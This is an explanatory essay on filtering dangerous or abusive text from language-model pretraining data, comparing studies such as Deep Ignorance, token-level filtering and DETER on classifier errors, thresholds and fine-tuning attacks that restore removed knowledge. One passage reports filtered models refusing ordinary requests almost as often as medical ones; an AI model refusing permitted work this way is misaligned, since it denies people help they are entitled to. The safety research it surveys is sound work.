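In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. Their filter, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, had an F1 of 0.94. The filtered model answered 30.8% of weapons-related multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by a third. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

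The F1 of 0.94 comes from an easy test. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write answers to harmful and harmless questions and tested the classifiers on those. They also read some of the real documents that the filter flagged and found the flags correct, but this check doesn't show which harmful documents the filter missed.

The researchers tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as a second step, with a prompt defining harmful content. It had the highest F1 on the synthetic documents, 0.96, but the two-step filter didn't reduce the trained model's weapons knowledge at all. They suspect that the synthetic answers were too unlike real training documents. If they are right, F1 on one kind of text didn't even predict which of two filters would work better on another kind.

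The filter in *Deep Ignorance* produced far more false positives. Its first stage is a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers related to biological threats. On a test set of biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had 58% precision and 98% recall. When the team added web pages, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%.

That recall figure doesn't measure recall on web pages. The team added only web pages that the list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. The same pages give a rough precision for web text. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 of them and marked only about 11% as containing the targeted knowledge. If its labels are right, nearly nine out of ten flagged web pages were false positives.

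The strictest version of the filter deleted every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. At a precision of 11%, about 7.5% of all documents in that stage were false positives and about 1% were correct removals. The false positive figure is close to that in the running example, where the filter wrongly removes 9.2% of the harmless papers.

The table shows the effect on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Training ended with a shorter stage that contained more scientific text, and the team filtered the two stages separately. The threat score averages two versions of a biology test, and the general score averages four broad tests.

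| Main stage | Final stage | Threat-related biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list, then classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Word list, then classifier | Word list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Even with so many false positives, the word list alone lowered general test scores by only half a point. Adding a classifier in the final stage raised those scores by more than two points and barely changed the threat score. Part of this gain may be noise, since two filtered models beat the unfiltered one. The team also filled the gaps in the final stage with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared.

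The experiment would not have shown how much running out of text harms a model, because the team trained every model on the same number of tokens and let the filtered models repeat a little of their data. A builder can replace a deleted web page with another, but has a limited supply of Supreme Court opinions.

Like the builders of Dolma, the team chose its classifier threshold based on how much text it would remove. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the final-stage documents, while a more ordinary 0.5 would have removed 2%. The team trained a model with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of the published comparison of filters, so it is unclear whether the stricter threshold helped.

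### Testing the classifier's errors

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests how much classifier error data filtering can tolerate. The researchers removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their token classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on web text, and their document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on whole documents. They measured success by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it would need about 7,000 times less to match token removal and about 30 times less to match document removal.

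Token removal also harmed biology performance less when the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text. On multiple-choice tests, it slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

The researchers then randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions to make it less accurate. It already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to about 19%. Small increases in error made the filter much less effective, but further increases had progressively smaller effects.

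A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier. When the filter removed many more tokens, it caught nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models could still learn the harmless subjects from what remained. At any given size, though, the stricter filters made models worse at everything.

Errors caused by a change of genre would cluster in certain genres rather than occur at random. A classifier trained on papers might catch almost every medical paper and miss almost every lecture transcript. The model would then train on complete, coherent lectures, and it would probably learn more from them than from the same number of words scattered across many documents. If so, the random flips understate the damage from missing a whole genre.

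*Deep Ignorance* anticipated this problem, because nearly all its expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. It used a language model to rewrite each threat-related paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, then added these versions to the classifier's training data.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train the model against some of the removed text. They first delete the documents a classifier ranks as most medical, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. At about 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's medical ability took an attacker 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone.

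This was still only 2.1 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the training data. The model became only slightly worse on general text. On biology questions, its error in predicting the right answers was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for filtering alone.

Their classifier reached an F1 of only 0.78 at its best threshold. For the text used in the extra steps, they chose a stricter threshold, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%. The documents that met it made up 5% of the corpus, so about 9% of the corpus was medical, if documents of both kinds are about equally long. More than half of the 20% they deleted must then have been harmless.

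The two thresholds differ because a false positive does more harm in the extra steps than in the filter. If the filter deletes a harmless biology article, the model misses one article, but if the extra steps also use that article, the model learns to be worse at biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they can't say how many such errors the method would tolerate.

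None of these experiments measured a classifier's false positive and miss rates in each genre and then traced their effects on the model. The tests of the word list on papers and web pages cover only part of the problem, and the random flips ignored genre. In the meantime, a builder has to combine an audit with a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be.

### When to remove a text

Let *p* be the chance that a text is harmful. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly removing a harmless text, and *b* the cost of a miss. Removing the text has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, because the removal is a mistake only if the text is harmless. Keeping it has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Removal is the cheaper choice when

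*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

which rearranges to

*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If missing a harmful text is as bad as removing a harmless one, the builder should remove texts that are more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad, the builder should remove any text with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

In the audit, 3.3% of the flagged scientific documents were harmful. Deleting them all makes sense only if a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a wrongful removal. That percentage is an estimate from 400 labelled documents, so the break-even ratio could be between about 17 and 51. Among comments, 64% of the flagged texts were harmful, so deleting them makes sense even if a miss is only 0.6 times as bad as a wrongful removal. A builder who uses one threshold for both genres is treating misses as far worse in science than in comments, probably without meaning to.

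Whether to delete the flagged documents depends only on the classifier's precision, so a small audit can often settle it. The miss rate matters when the builder is considering lowering the threshold or adding another classifier.

To set a threshold for single texts, the builder needs the calibration curve for the genre. If a classifier's scores are calibrated on comments, and the builder wants to remove any comment with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, the right threshold is 0.10.

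Only about 0.5% of science documents are harmful. Even if harmful texts looked the same in both genres, and harmless texts did too, this lower prevalence would multiply the odds of harm at every score by about 0.045. A paper with a score of 0.8 would have a 15% chance of being harmful, and the right threshold would be 0.71. Because the classifier also misclassifies anatomy as abuse, the threshold would have to be even higher.

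The effects of errors also differ between genres. Wrongly removing a document does more damage when the document is long, when nothing similar can replace it, or when its subject is important for the model's intended use. The PubMed result suggests that biomedical papers are hard to replace with text from elsewhere. The damage from missing a harmful document depends mainly on the kind of harm. Adding one more insult to a million others in the training data hardly affects the model, but adding one clear set of instructions for making a weapon might.

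That last case also shows where the rule fails, because the rule assumes that catching half the harmful texts prevents half the damage. If a model can learn a dangerous procedure from a handful of documents, catching 58% of them may achieve almost nothing, while catching the last few could prevent a great deal of harm. No rule for single texts can capture this effect, so the builder then has to compare whole filters by training small models on their output, as the experiments above did.

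### Comparing the responses

The table applies the rule to the scientific documents. The first row comes from the audit, and the others are based on assumptions. The second reader is a language model that marks as harmful 90% of the flagged documents that are harmful and 20% of those that are harmless. The retrained classifier catches 70% of all harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

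| Response | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Beats removing nothing if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything flagged | 3,090 | 91,910 | 30 wrongful removals |
| Delete what a second reader confirms | 2,780 | 18,400 | 6.6 wrongful removals |
| Delete what a retrained classifier flags | 3,750 | 9,950 | 2.7 wrongful removals |

The second reader saves about 73,500 harmless documents and lets about 310 harmful ones back in. A builder should skip it only if letting in one harmful document is worse than wrongly removing about 240 harmless ones. This is a strong argument for using a second reader, even a mediocre one, and the results from *Deep Ignorance* support it.

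In the Anthropic result, however, the second reader looked best on synthetic text and then failed on the real corpus, so the builder should test a second reader on flagged documents from each genre before using it. People could also check the roughly 21,000 documents that the second reader confirms. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,800 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

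Retraining does best in the table because it can also catch harmful documents that the old classifier missed. On code reviews, retraining one classifier on developers' own comments cut its miss rate from 72% to 11%. But the audit found only 17 harmful scientific documents, far too few to train on. The builder would have to search for more and keep the audit sample for testing.

*Deep Ignorance* rewrote labelled texts into other genres. This is an easy way to get training examples, but it works only for some kinds of harm. A dangerous laboratory method is still dangerous in a lecture, but a threat may stop being harmful in a court opinion, so its old label can't be reused without checking.

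The token-filtering study found that coarse labels can also be good enough. Token classifiers trained only on sentence or document labels made slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on a small one's imperfect labels outperformed the small one, but a document classifier trained the same way did worse than the classifier that had labeled its data. Someone with a few thousand imperfect labels on court opinions might therefore do better with a classifier that marks words than with one that judges whole opinions.

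Setting a separate threshold for each genre takes less work than retraining, and it works if higher-scoring documents in the genre are more likely to be harmful. That may not be true in the audited example. If 4% of the documents just below the threshold are harmful, as in the earlier illustration of score bands, harmful documents are slightly more common there than among the flagged documents. Raising the threshold would keep many harmless papers from being flagged, but it wouldn't help the classifier find the harmful ones.

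The simplest response is to exempt a trusted source altogether, as Dolma's builders in effect did for academic papers. In the running example, this would leave all 5,350 harmful documents in the corpus, about 0.5% of the total. Exemption is probably right for abusive language, since journals publish little of it and much of that is quotation. It would be a serious mistake for dangerous knowledge, because scientific papers are a likely place to find it.

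### Removing less than a whole document

False positives remove much less text if the builder deletes flagged passages instead of whole documents. If the classifier flags two sentences in a 180-sentence paper, deleting only those two loses about 1% of the text instead of the whole paper, so the builder can use a far lower threshold. But the classifier then has to find every harmful sentence, not just one per document, and removing a sentence can leave the next one making no sense.

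The token-filtering study tried two ways to limit this problem. One replaces each flagged token with a marker that hides it. The other, loss masking, leaves the text in place but doesn't train the model to predict the flagged tokens. Hiding tokens removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. Loss masking seems better suited to a court opinion that quotes a threat, because the model can learn from the judge's response with the threat in context, without being trained to write threats. The study tested loss masking only on medical text, so its effect on quoted abuse is unknown.

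Token removal also had a safety advantage when the researchers trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained with whole documents removed had trouble telling the two apart and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

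Tagging keeps flagged text in the training data but puts a special token in front of it, and the builder later asks the model for untagged text. A false positive does little harm, because the model still learns from the wrongly flagged text. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which this method was particularly effective at steering models away from unwanted behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out its main weakness, which is that the model also learns from the harmful text, and a user may be able to draw out what it learned. Tagging is therefore better suited to insults than to text about weapons.

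In rewriting, a language model restates a flagged text without its harmful parts. For a web page or forum post, this could keep most of the useful content. It is a poor choice for genres where the exact words matter, such as court opinions and novels, because the result is no longer what the court or author wrote. Deletion, tagging and rewriting all act only on texts the classifier flags, so none of them helps with harmful texts it misses.

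### How strict should the filter be?

The case for strict filtering is that false positives have so far done little harm to trained models. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI wrote that its results moved it towards thinking that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". Its word list had removed about a tenth of the training data. Most of the removed text was harmless, but losing it had little effect on most test results.

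Misses are also hard to repair after training. The token-filtering study tried to remove medical knowledge from a fully trained model, but an attacker could restore it with 13 times less medical text than it took to teach medicine to a model trained with hidden tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on threat-related papers, whereas safeguards added after training failed early. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

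These arguments are much weaker for abusive language than for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also tested another project's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. It suggests that a filter can withhold knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A model needs no precise knowledge to become abusive, and can pick up the tendency almost anywhere. This is speculation, but it fits the finding that heavily filtered models became worse at recognising toxicity.

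Strict filtering is also less useful if a model can look things up. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on threat-related questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A builder who plans to give a model web search should therefore accept fewer false positives from the filter.

The measured effect of false positives may be small partly because of what the researchers tested. General tests contain few questions about case law, nineteenth-century newspapers or the plots of violent novels, so a model could lose most of its ability to answer questions about them without scoring lower. The losses can also be uneven within a genre, as with the word list that flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people.

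How a builder should handle the scientific documents depends on which harm they are trying to prevent. If the harm is abuse, deleting 30 harmless papers for each harmful one is hard to justify, and exempting the papers or masking the flagged sentences would be better. If the harm is knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, a ratio of 30 to 1 might be acceptable, but a classifier trained on comments is the wrong tool for finding that knowledge.
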